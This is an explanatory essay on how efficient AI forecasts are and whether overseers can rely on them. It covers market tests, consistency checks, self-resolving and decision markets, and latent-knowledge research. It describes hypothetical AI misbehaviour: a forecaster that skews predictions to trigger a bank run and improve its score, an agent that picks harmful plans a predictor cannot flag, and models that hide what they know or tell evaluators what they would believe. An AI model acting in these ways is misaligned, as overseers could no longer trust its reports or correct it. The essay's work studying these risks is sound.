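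Good Judgment cites one case in which human forecasters seem to have beaten an AI. The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US Federal Reserve decisions. Good Judgment says the AI did about as well as the market, and that its explanations show it relied heavily on market data. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of an interest rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at one point below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, so a ticket paying $1 on a cut, bought at the AI's lowest probability, would have gained more than 10 cents. This is a single event chosen by Good Judgment, which sells the superforecasters' forecasts.

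The same company compared superforecasters with Polymarket's prices for 16 Senate races. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives Brier scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, assuming that the Democrat would win the undecided race in Alaska. The superforecasters would also have led if the Republican had won. But they had given the Democrats in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan higher chances than Polymarket's prices did, and all three won. Races in one election tend to swing together, so these 16 results are much weaker evidence than 16 independent ones.

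### Underestimates of AI progress

AI forecasters may not meet Arbital's definition of efficiency on questions about AI, if people can predict that the forecasts will underestimate AI progress. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, found by its AI.

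One surprise proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. If a bettor had announced beforehand that the chance was 20%, and had bet accordingly at the odds implied by 5%, her money would have been multiplied by 0.20/0.05, or 4. That is less than the factor of 5 that Shafer suggests might merit attention.

The case for a predictable error therefore rests on repetition. Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives many examples:

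- In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium ones in about 2054.
- In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. The two companies passed $100 billion in July.

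But these misses are not independent, because the first two reflect the same jump in mathematical ability, and faster progress probably raised revenue as well. If AI progress was faster than expected over these 18 months, dozens of forecasts would all be too low, and we would learn little more from all of them than from one. Todd also chose the examples after seeing the outcomes. Some forecasts were right, including the common expectation that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

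Not every group underestimated AI progress, either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey whose respondents were roughly junior AI professionals. Their median forecasts for 2025 were mostly on target for benchmarks related to AI research and development. If people in the field were right while superforecasters were too low, they could have predicted the superforecasters' errors, but both groups would have to answer the same questions before we could tell.

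The 5% forecast is not evidence of inefficiency relative to top human forecasters, because they made the same error as the AI systems. It would be evidence of inefficiency only relative to somebody who knew better and whom we could have identified at the time. Todd was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, yet gave only a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027, and so would have had no reason to buy tickets for 2026 at 5 cents. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict such progress in mathematics, but with enough public predictions, somebody will turn out to be right.

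Forecasts on other platforms are higher, but they were for different questions. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium Prize Problem, whatever year that happens (isinlor, 2020, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI*). In June 2026, 17 forecasters gave a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030 on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which requires the AI to work alone and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Someone could agree with either forecast and still give 5% for 2026. The expert panel described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* considered when AI would *help* solve such a problem, which is easier than solving it alone.

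People inside AI companies are the most likely to have made more accurate forecasts. Todd finds that company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic, and only slightly so. They see unpublished results, so their advantage may resemble that of the employees who knew they were about to resign. An AI forecaster that can't see those results could still be efficient relative to everyone who had only public information.

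Trends, however, were public, and Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that some people gained a large edge in forecasting AI capabilities just by taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously. If so, an AI forecaster had the information it needed to make the same forecasts, and its failure to do so was a predictable error of the kind that efficiency rules out. But we know only in hindsight which trends continued. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and made forecasts about halfway between the faster and slower trends.

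To show that the error was predictable, a bettor would have to fix a rule before the outcomes were known. The rule might extend the recent trend, or move each forecast by the previous year's average error. Todd suggests another rule in hindsight, that whatever AI company leaders expect within six months will take six to 18 months. The bettor would then have to apply the rule to every AI question on a published list, count closely related questions as one, and make money betting at the forecasters' stated probabilities.

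Such a test can start now for 2027, but it may come too late to settle what was predictable in 2026. Forecasters have also seen the misses and may already have raised their estimates. A rule that fails next year might still have worked last year, just as some patterns in share prices vanish once investors discover them. Old forecasts could help if researchers take a rule that was published at the time and test it on every question that was then open.

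## Questions that never resolve, and forecasts that change outcomes

All the tests so far compare forecasts with outcomes. If nobody ever learns the outcome, no ticket pays and nobody can compute a score. It is then trivially true that no trader can profit from the forecaster's errors, however absurd the forecasts are. There are four ways in which a question can cause trouble:

- The answer may come too late, as with a question about the year 2050.
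- The question may be about what would have happened, such as whether a bank would have survived without a rescue.
- Nobody may be able to check the answer, for instance whether a huge program contains a flaw that no auditor can find. A ticket can then pay only on some judge's verdict, so an efficient price predicts the judge, mistakes included.
- The forecast may change the answer, as when a warning about a bank makes its customers withdraw their money.

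The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which four leading AI models forecast disasters up to 2100. Many of the questions resolve late. In September, the models' median forecast was a 6% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity by the end of 2050. A panel of experts who answered a similar question put the chance at 2%.

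If the experts are right, a trader who sells a ticket at 6 cents has to set aside 94 cents for 24 years to gain 4 cents on average, a return of less than 0.2% a year. Someone who thinks the risk is higher than 6% could buy the ticket, but it pays only after a catastrophe, when the money may be worth little, and nobody could collect on a ticket for human extinction.

Agreement between forecasters is sometimes the only available evidence of their accuracy. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that two AI systems gave 7% and 8.8% chances that Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. One of the AI systems added that the United States does not routinely count colds, so the question might not resolve even in 2040. Top humans and AI systems also agreed on 5% for the Millennium Problem. Such agreement is mildly reassuring, but forecasters who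 read the same sources can share the same errors.

### Checks that need no outcomes

A trader who finds contradictory forecasts can lock in a profit without knowing the answer, as the bookmaker did with two tickets at 51 cents. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses this to test AI forecasters on questions that are still open. It treats the AI's probabilities as the opening prices of an automated market that follows Hanson's scoring rule. A trader who moves a price from *p* to *p*′ receives ln(*p*′/*p*) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*)) if it does not. The paper measures the AI's inconsistency as the largest profit a trader can guarantee.

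Suppose an AI gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning and a 50% chance of not winning. The trader's best move is to lower the first price to 55.05% and the second to 44.95%. If the candidate wins, the trader loses 8.61 cents on the first trade and gains 9.62 on the second. If the candidate loses, the trader gains 11.66 cents and loses 10.65. The profit is 1.01 cents either way. In general, if the AI gives an event probability *a* and its negation probability *b*, the guaranteed profit is

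−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

Near 50%, this is roughly the square of the gap between *a* + *b* and 1, so a gap of one percentage point yields only a hundredth of a cent. The same gap yields more near 0% or 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points less than 100%, but they yield 5.7 cents.

Paleka and colleagues apply ten such checks. For example, an AI should give the same probability to a question and a reworded version of it, and the probability of "A and B" should equal the probability of A times the probability of B given A. A forecaster fails a check if the guaranteed profit is at least 1 cent, which is about as inconsistent as the 60% and 50% above. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of 2024, failed 58% of the negation checks and 56% of the rewording checks on questions from forecasting platforms. Later models may do much better.

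Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. For the check on conditional probabilities, the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so that check is a poor guide to accuracy. Part of the correlation probably arises because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate.

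Removing contradictions from forecasts doesn't necessarily remove errors. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to agree with one another, the model became more consistent on the checks they had targeted, but not reliably more accurate. A program that answers 50% to every question passes seven of their ten consistency checks. A forecaster could even pass all ten and be wrong about everything, by being sure that the wrong candidate will win and answering every related question accordingly. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, when researchers can see whether the most consistent forecasters were also the most accurate.

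Researchers can also check forecasts about 2050 before then by looking at how they change over time. As with a logical inductor's prices, nobody should be able to predict that next month's forecast will be higher than this month's. But this only tests a forecaster against its own later opinions, so a forecaster that never changes its mind passes.

### Markets that pay out on a later forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, design a market that never needs the true answer. People forecast one after another, and each can see the earlier forecasts. After every forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecast, *r*, then takes the place of the truth. The last *k* people receive a flat fee, and everybody before them earns money for moving the forecast towards *r*. Someone who changed it from *q*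 to *q*′ receives

*r* ln(*q*′/*q*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*′)/(1 − *q*)).

If she raised the forecast from 50% to 60% and the last forecast is 80%, she gains about 10 cents on a scale of $1. If the last forecast is 40%, she loses 6 cents.

She might be tempted to exaggerate, because later forecasters learn from her forecast, and agreement on a confident forecast pays more than agreement on an uncertain one. The gap of *k* people is meant to prevent this, because their clues gradually outweigh hers. Srinivasan and colleagues' bound implies that a gap of 21 people is enough to keep her influence on the last forecast below one percentage point if each later clue points to the right answer 80% of the time. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, the bound requires 149 people.

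With a large enough gap, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that:

- everyone starts from the same probabilities, reasons perfectly and cares only about average winnings, and everyone knows this;
- the clues are independent of one another once we know the answer;
- every clue carries some minimum of information, and none is almost conclusive.

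In another equilibrium, everybody repeats the same forecast. This is unattractive because nobody improves on anyone else's forecast, so they all earn nothing. Everybody could also swap yes and no, but Srinivasan and colleagues consider that less plausible.

AI forecasters are likely to violate the assumption of independent clues, because they learn from much of the same text. If all of them have read the same mistaken article, the last forecaster will repeat the mistake, and the market will reward those who predicted it. Similarly, if only one forecaster understands a question, the market rewards her correct answer only if the forecasters after her believe it. In the model they do, because they assume she is honest and know what her forecast implies about her clue.

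*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is sceptical of self-resolving markets and compares them to bubbles, in which an asset has no value apart from what later buyers will pay. In one case, traders bet on the results of experiments, but the experiments took too long, so researchers paid the traders according to the final prices. The market had predicted 75% of the results correctly, but this is no evidence for self-resolving markets, since the traders had expected the actual results to count. Srinivasan and colleagues themselves call experiments on self-resolving markets the most important next step.

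### Forecasts that decide what we do

We can never observe what a rejected option would have led to, but we can collect forecasts for every option beforehand and score the forecast for the option we choose. Hanson proposed decision markets that work this way. Each action has its own market, the decision maker picks the action with the best forecast, and bets on the other actions are void.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, shows how a decision market can reward a false forecast. A manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market forecasts are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. An expert agrees with the forecast for B but believes A's chance is 70%. If she only corrects A's forecast, the manager still hires B, the bets on A are void, and she earns nothing. If she also pushes B's forecast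 down to 69%, the manager hires A and she expects to profit from her correction. She loses nothing on her false forecast for B, because the bets on B are then void.

*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* identifies two features of these markets that tempt traders to distort prices. Bets on the rejected option are void, so distorting its price can cost nothing, and the prices influence which option the decision maker rejects. In 2010, Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can make honesty the best policy for every expert in such a market.

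The remedy is to leave some of the choice to chance. Chen and colleagues give every action at least a small probability and divide the score for the chosen action by the probability it had. Suppose the manager hires the developer with the worse forecast 10% of the time. A forecast about that developer then counts one time in ten, but with ten times the weight. The table shows the expert's expected reward, measured as the improvement in the Brier score:

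| | Always hire the favourite | Hire the other developer 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Honest forecasts | 0 | 0.0100 |
| B lowered to 69% | 0.0100 | −0.0021 |

With the random choice, the expert gains 0.0100 by correcting A's forecast, whatever she says about B, and loses 0.11², or 0.0121, if she lies about B.

Chen and colleagues prove that some randomness is unavoidable. If an action has no chance of being taken, an expert's forecast about it cannot affect her score, so she has no reason to report it honestly. This randomness means that the manager knowingly hires the worse candidate one time in ten. Reducing this to one time in a hundred means multiplying some scores by 100, and as the probability approaches zero, the manager's largest possible payout grows without limit. The guarantee also covers only one forecast at a time, so an expert who forecasts twice may still mislead the others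 with her first forecast and profit from their mistakes with her second.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes asking for forecasts of a proxy and using them to choose the action without randomness. For example, the manager might ask how well each developer will do in a short trial that both take.

### Conditional and causal questions

A conditional forecast can be correct and still misrepresent the effect of a decision. Suppose a health programme reduces deaths by a fifth, from 300 to 240 in a severe epidemic and from 100 to 80 in a mild one. If the government adopts it in severe epidemics but not in mild ones, the correct forecast is 240 deaths with the programme and 100 without it. Nobody can profit by betting against these numbers, but someone who took them for the programme's effect would cancel it. Governments seldom decide by coin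 toss, which would remove the problem by making severe epidemics equally common with and without the programme.

In Alexander's political example, a bad economy in 2026 may help the Democrats win that year's election and then continue into 2027. A Democratic victory would then predict a bad economy in 2027 without causing it.

Several companies already sell conditional AI forecasts, but there is little evidence of how good they are. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around late 2025 and found them significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the concept. In November 2026, experts there thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions, but would not say whether it was better or worse than an average smart person. They expected a new benchmark to give a clearer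 answer within a few months.

The institute's own dashboard includes conditional forecasts. Its four models estimated how the best AI would score on a capabilities index in March 2027. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own estimate, its forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose, and the four models' combined forecast rose by a factor of 1.42. A high score might also be a sign of weak regulation or fierce competition, so holding the score down would not necessarily reduce the risk by as much.

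An AI might answer causal questions by making many conditional forecasts. It could forecast the economy for every combination of the election result and nine other yes-or-no facts, such as whether the country is at war, and then compare cases that differ only in who won. That takes 1,024 forecasts, which is too many for a person but feasible for an AI. The comparison is still misleading if the list leaves out something that affects both the election and the economy. At least one company does something similar, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

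History happens only once, so researchers can rarely check such answers in the real world. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change a single decision and play on as many times as they like, which lets them measure the decision's effect directly. They can also compare an AI's performance on ordinary, conditional and causal questions about the same games. The real world is harder to forecast than a game, but the drop in performance from one type of question to the next might be similar in both.

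### Forecasts that make themselves true

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, points out that forecasts are often attempts to shape the future. He quotes Carissa Véliz, who wrote a book on prediction and power, as saying that the only sure way to know where people will be tomorrow is to make them be there. A forecaster can also influence events just by being believed.

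Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Readers react to the forecast. If the AI announces a probability *p*, the true probability of a bank run becomes

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

If the AI forecasts 30%, the true probability is about 25%. The forecast and the true probability are equal at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of these forecasts is correct once the newspaper has printed it. No trader, however well informed, can profit on average by betting against any of them. The AI is efficient relative to everyone with any of the three forecasts, but its choice among them determines whether the bank will probably survive.

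A proper scoring rule no longer guarantees honesty either. With this formula, a forecast of 100% has the best expected Brier score. It makes the true probability of a run 94.6%, so its expected score is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the correct forecasts of 10% and 90%. An AI that optimized only its score, and accounted for its own influence, would therefore forecast 100% and make a bank run very likely. Its forecast would also be inefficient, since anyone could sell it tickets for $1 and gain an average of 5.4 cents on each.

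Exaggerating improves the AI's score because it makes the outcome easier to predict. If the AI says 91% instead of 90%, the true probability rises to about 90.6%. The mismatch adds only about 0.00001 to the expected Brier score, while the greater certainty lowers it by about 0.005. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the true probabilities exactly, unless it is at 0% or 100%.

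For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues can make the mismatch as small as they like with a special scoring rule, provided there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. But the rule may have to penalise some errors far more heavily than others. For example, if each percentage point in the forecast can move the true probability by at most half a point, keeping the mismatch below one point requires their rule to penalise errors near 67% about 65 times as heavily as errors near 50%. They also prove that no proper scoring rule can make the mismatch arbitrarily small for questions with three or more possible answers. Even when the rule works, some correct forecasts give the AI a higher expected score than others, so it will favour either the highest or the lowest.

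Another approach is to train the AI to ignore its influence on the outcome. It makes a forecast, observes how often the event happens after that forecast, adjusts the forecast to match, and repeats. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such methods lead to correct forecasts under suitable conditions. Markets do too when every trader is too small to move the price much, because no single trader can then gain by steering the outcome.

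This removes the incentive to manipulate people, but the forecasts still influence the outcome. In the bank example, an AI that adjusts this way will end up at 10% if it starts just below 60%, and at 90% if it starts just above.

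## What relative efficiency offers to oversight

People who supervise a very capable AI may be unable to follow its reasoning. Efficiency seems to offer a way around this:

1. The AI's forecasts are efficient relative to its overseers.
2. The overseers can ask it what will happen if they approve a proposed action.
3. They can therefore act on its answers without following its reasoning.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes a proposed design that works much like this, called Scientist AI, a project of the nonprofit LawZero. At its core, a Predictor only estimates probabilities, and separate code decides what to do with them. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor first estimates the likely benefits and harms. The system blocks an action if it would raise the odds of harm, compared with doing nothing,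 by more than a set factor. If that factor is 2 and the chance of a serious failure without the patch is 1 in 1,000, the system blocks the patch when the Predictor estimates that the chance with it is more than about 2 in 1,000.

The evidence for the first premise is incomplete. The best AI systems forecast public events about as accurately as professionals do, but nobody seems to have tested whether professionals could improve the AI's forecasts. The forecasting contests also covered elections and prices, not what a patch will do to a company's network.

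The tolerance also has to suit the stakes. An AI that puts the chance of an accident at 0% when it is 0.5% is still efficient to within one cent a ticket. If the accident would cost $100 million, overseers who trust the AI ignore an expected loss of $500,000.

The second premise requires good conditional forecasts, and in late 2025 AI systems were worse at these than at ordinary forecasts. Forecasts about rejected actions also never resolve, because those actions are not taken.

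Even if both premises hold, the conclusion may not follow, because the overseers may be the wrong class for the forecasts to be efficient against. Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible plans are harmful and no human can tell which. A forecast of a 1% chance of harm for every plan is efficient relative to humans. But suppose another AI chooses which plan to propose, can recognise the harmful ones, and prefers them because they make more money. Every plan that reaches the overseers is now harmful, but the forecast is still 1%. The forecasts therefore have to be efficient relative to whoever picks the plans. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded LawZero, acknowledges a similar problem in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), where he says that developers must also design the agents not to exploit weaknesses in the Predictor.

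### When to accept the AI's forecast

An overseer who disagrees with the AI can use a form of the encompassing test to decide how far to trust it:

1. She writes down her own forecast, *r*, before she sees the AI's forecast, *p*.
2. Once many questions have resolved, she finds the number *c* for which *c*(*r* − *p*) best predicts the AI's errors, *y* − *p*.
3. On new questions of the same kind, she uses *p* + *c*(*r* − *p*).

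She should accept the AI's forecast unchanged if *c* is 0 and keep her own if *c* is 1. Suppose *c* is 0.1 and the two forecasts usually differ by 20 percentage points. She should then move the AI's forecast 2 points toward her own, and she could earn about 2 cents a ticket by betting on her side of each disagreement. Few decisions depend on 2 points, so she can usually accept the AI's forecast. She would need roughly 1,900 resolved questions to detect an edge that small.

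She should make an exception when she knows something the AI may not, for instance that a supplier went bankrupt this morning. She can tell the AI and ask again.

Bengio proposes a more cautious rule for questions about harm. The overseers ask whether the probability of harm is below a limit, and the Predictor answers "true", "false" or "unknown". They act only if the answer is "true". Bengio argues that, with enough data and computing power, the Predictor might still withhold answers it has but would not assign high confidence to a false statement. The rule therefore treats "unknown" as a reason not to act, so it also blocks safe actions whenever the Predictor is unsure.

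### Paying people to find errors

Overseers could also pay other people or AI systems to look for predictable errors. No published scheme seems to do this for AI forecasts, but a simple one would let anyone bet against the overseers at the AI's stated probabilities. Someone who thinks the AI underestimates delays on railway projects would announce this claim and bet on the next hundred projects. If she is wrong and the forecasts are efficient relative to her, she gains nothing on average, so baseless claims cost the overseers little. If she is right, they pay her winnings and correct the forecasts.

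The limit on bets determines which errors are worth looking for. In the earlier example, election research took $1,000 of work and bets were limited to 20,000 tickets, so a year without a winner is evidence of efficiency only to within about 5 cents. The overseers would have to allow 200,000 tickets to make half-cent errors worth finding.

These bets work only on questions whose answers eventually become known. Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes a reward that does not need the true answer. One model predicts what a human overseer will eventually think about a question. A second model, the adversary, earns more reward the further it moves the overseer's opinion from that prediction. Suppose the first model predicts that she will be 70% confident that a plan is safe. The adversary shows her a flaw that lowers her confidence to 40%, and the first model learns to predict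 40%. The adversary may then raise her confidence to 55% by answering its own objection. Training continues until the predictions stop changing.

At that point, the adversary cannot profit from the first model's errors. But that model forecasts the overseer's final opinion rather than the plan's safety, and Hubinger accepts that false arguments may persuade people more than true ones. The adversary must also maximize only its next reward, because otherwise it could earn more by releasing information in small pieces.

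Another limit, a commenter points out, is that the human has to reach the answer from the arguments alone. If each argument can add only two numbers, checking the sum of 1,000 numbers takes about 1,000 arguments. In a debate between two AI systems, the judge can follow the disputed half of the sum at each step and needs only about ten arguments.

*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) describes a version of market making in which language models trade by adding evidence and updating a shared probability.

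### Buying information that the buyer cannot judge

An overseer may want to buy information from AI agents that know more than she does. She cannot judge its value until she sees it, but once she has seen it, she has no need to pay. In an earlier design, the Information Bazaar, a language model reads the information and decides whether to buy it for her.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, show that buyers can overvalue information even if they read it first. In their example, a buyer initially gives an event a 10% chance. A seller knows a striking fact that would raise her estimate to 40%, and some context that would then lower it to 20%. The buyer expects her logarithmic score to improve by 0.31 if she sees only the fact, but by only 0.04 if she sees both. The seller therefore earns more by leaving out the context.

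Their remedy for markets is to let the buyer's model return to the market for advice on what to buy, and then for advice on that advice, up to a fixed number of rounds. The model keeps everything it has bought for its later decisions. This matters in another of their examples, where somebody chooses between raw beans, boiled beans and rice. In the first round, the model can buy the information that beans are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. In the second, it can buy the information that boiling removes the toxin. It will choose rice if it uses the second round only to decide what to buy in the first, but if it remembers what it learned, it will choose boiled beans, which are best. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that an ideal buyer who has not yet seen any offers expects to do at least as well with this method as with any other that uses only purchased information.

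Training an AI requires a different mechanism, because the AI has to produce the information instead of looking it up. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use many copies of the same model:

1. The first copy gives the overseer some information about a decision.
2. Each later copy can add more information or stay silent.
3. After each message, the overseer notes what she would now decide.
4. At the end, she rewards each copy for how much its message improved her decision, judged by everything she has learned, minus the cost of producing it.

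Suppose the first copy reveals only the striking fact and the second adds the context, leaving the overseer at 20%. Judged by that final probability, the first copy loses 0.05 because moving her from 10% to 40% worsened her expected score by that amount, and the second gains 0.09 for the improvement from moving her to 20%. If the first copy had revealed both facts, it would have gained 0.04 (ignoring costs), so it now does better by being honest about the context.

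Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that in equilibrium the first copy gives information that no later copy can profitably challenge, and the other copies stay silent. The overseer then has to read only one message.

The mechanism can still suppress a true and useful argument if defending it takes too much effort. Suppose the overseer prefers plan A, but a short argument shows that B is better. An objection to the argument is easy to raise and has a sound reply, but working out the reply takes 100 times as much effort as the choice is worth. No copy will produce the reply, so the first copy does not make the argument, and the overseer chooses A. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove a limit on such losses that depends on the effort needed to defend the right answer, but have not yet done so.

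The market version comes with a working server but no experiments. The theorem about copies assumes that the overseer draws the right conclusion from every message and that all the copies know the same things. In the theorem, every message is also judged by her final opinion, so if none of the messages reveals that her opinion is wrong, the copies are rewarded for an error.

### What an AI knows but does not report

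The main objection to the oversight argument is that people can establish efficiency only on questions that somebody has asked and settled, while overseers most need honest answers to unsettled ones. An AI may know more than it reports, and may answer differently when it expects nobody to check.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) made this a research problem at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on making AI systems do what people intend. They imagine an AI that controls a building to protect a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted footage looks good. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might lead to the diamond disappearing while the footage still shows it in place.

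The predictor would then forecast the footage perfectly. Nobody could win a bet against it about what the camera will show, but the overseers would not learn that the diamond was gone. The predictor must take account of what happens in the room to forecast the footage, so the information the overseers need is somewhere in its internal calculations.

An obvious approach is to train a second part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Its trainers would use simple cases where people know the answer and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. But at least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. The *human simulator* answers with what a person would believe after watching the footage. They give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, but not when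 people would be fooled.

Mistakes in the training data make this worse. Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 pieces of code as correct or faulty but misses the same subtle fault in 20 of them. A reporter that gives the true answers agrees with 980 labels, while one that imitates the engineer can agree with all 1,000.

### Progress since 2021

Christiano and colleagues were optimistic about making significant progress by the end of 2022. Researchers have since found ways to extract some hidden knowledge, but no general solution.

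One strategy in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares two cases that look identical on camera, though a diamond is safe in only one of them. A human simulator, which answers as a person watching the footage would, must give the same answer in both, so trainers could reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. This does not guarantee honesty, because the answers might depend on some other difference between the cases.

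Other researchers look inside the model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reviews work in which simple statistical tools recovered correct answers from a language model's internal activity even when its output was wrong. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it, then compared methods of uncovering it. Because the researchers know the fact, they can measure how well each method works. But facts deliberately trained into a model may be easier to find than knowledge the model developed by itself.

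*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under many levels of supervision and telling it which level applies. The hope is that the model learns how answers change as evaluators improve, and can then answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it.

A theorem from June 2026 limits what training on answers alone can guarantee. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a model an evaluation simulator if it gives the answers that its evaluator would believe. They prove two results:

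- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict, every fully capable model becomes an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator.

The second result applies to any training method that selects models only by their performance. It shows that dishonesty is possible, but not how likely it is. It also does not rule out methods that examine a model's internals as well as its answers.

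According to Friedl and colleagues, their results also cover Scientist AI, LawZero's design, which tries to avoid the problem by changing the training data. If a company announces that its product is safe, the data record only that the company said so. The claim that the product is safe becomes a separate statement, and the Predictor must give it a probability. Overseers can then ask for what is true (the direct translator's answer) instead of what people would say (the human simulator's answer).

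The LawZero paper and Friedl and colleagues can both be right, because the LawZero paper does not claim certainty. (Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers.) It argues that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that would cause serious harm by repeatedly underestimating danger. It puts the probability at no more than *C* × *R*, where *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with about the same training score, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. The paper gives theoretical reasons to expect both numbers to be small. It also concedes that it has not fully solved the problem of latent knowledge, since the Predictor might hold beliefs that it cannot put into words.

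ARC now tries to explain how neural networks produce their behaviour so that researchers can predict when it will change. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano notes that we can find out how often a language model solves random mathematics problems only by running it. A good explanation of the model would let us calculate the rate, and might also reveal that the model's answers are honest only under certain conditions. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

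Such explanations would help most with rare failures. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) explains that a failure can be too rare to show up in random tests but become much more common when conditions change. If an AI gives a disastrous answer once in a million questions, 10,000 tests have only a 1% chance of revealing it. But the Alignment Research Center's methods are still at an early stage. It recently launched a public contest to improve them on small networks with random settings, which are far simpler than a trained language model.

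### Who looked for the errors?

Even on questions that resolve, finding no errors means little if the people checking were unlikely to find any. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI's forecasts contain a serious predictable error. If the checkers would find such an error 90% of the time, and they find nothing, the chance falls to 9%. If they would find it 10% of the time, the chance falls only to 47%.

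People who supervise AI agents can misjudge how well they have checked the agents' work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes subtly faulty. They often missed the subtle faults while feeling highly confident, and many ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the problem.

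A reputation for accuracy can also discourage checking. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers, apparently language models, checked drafts that contained errors 30% of the time. When the reviewers knew the true rate, they looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When the experimenters told them that the rate was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and wrong figures reached the client in 22.5% of cases. The reviewers could find the errors, since they corrected the figure every time they looked up a line that exposed it. So if overseers hear that an AI is efficient relative to them, they may stop looking for errors, and finding none will no longer be evidence that the AI is efficient.

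Checking enough cases also takes time. As a rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below *q* takes about 3/*q* careful checks that all find no error. That is about 67 checks for a rate of 4.5%, and 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%.

An overseer who forms her opinions by asking the AI cannot test its forecasts, because her forecast always equals the AI's and she never wants to bet against it. The AI is efficient relative to her even if its forecasts are absurd.

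People helped by a different AI might make a better comparison class. In principle, they can find every error that unaided people can, and more. But they may trust the assistant too much and check less than they would alone. If the assistant learned from the same text as the AI they are checking, it may make the same errors. No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI-assisted people are better at finding predictable errors in another AI's forecasts.

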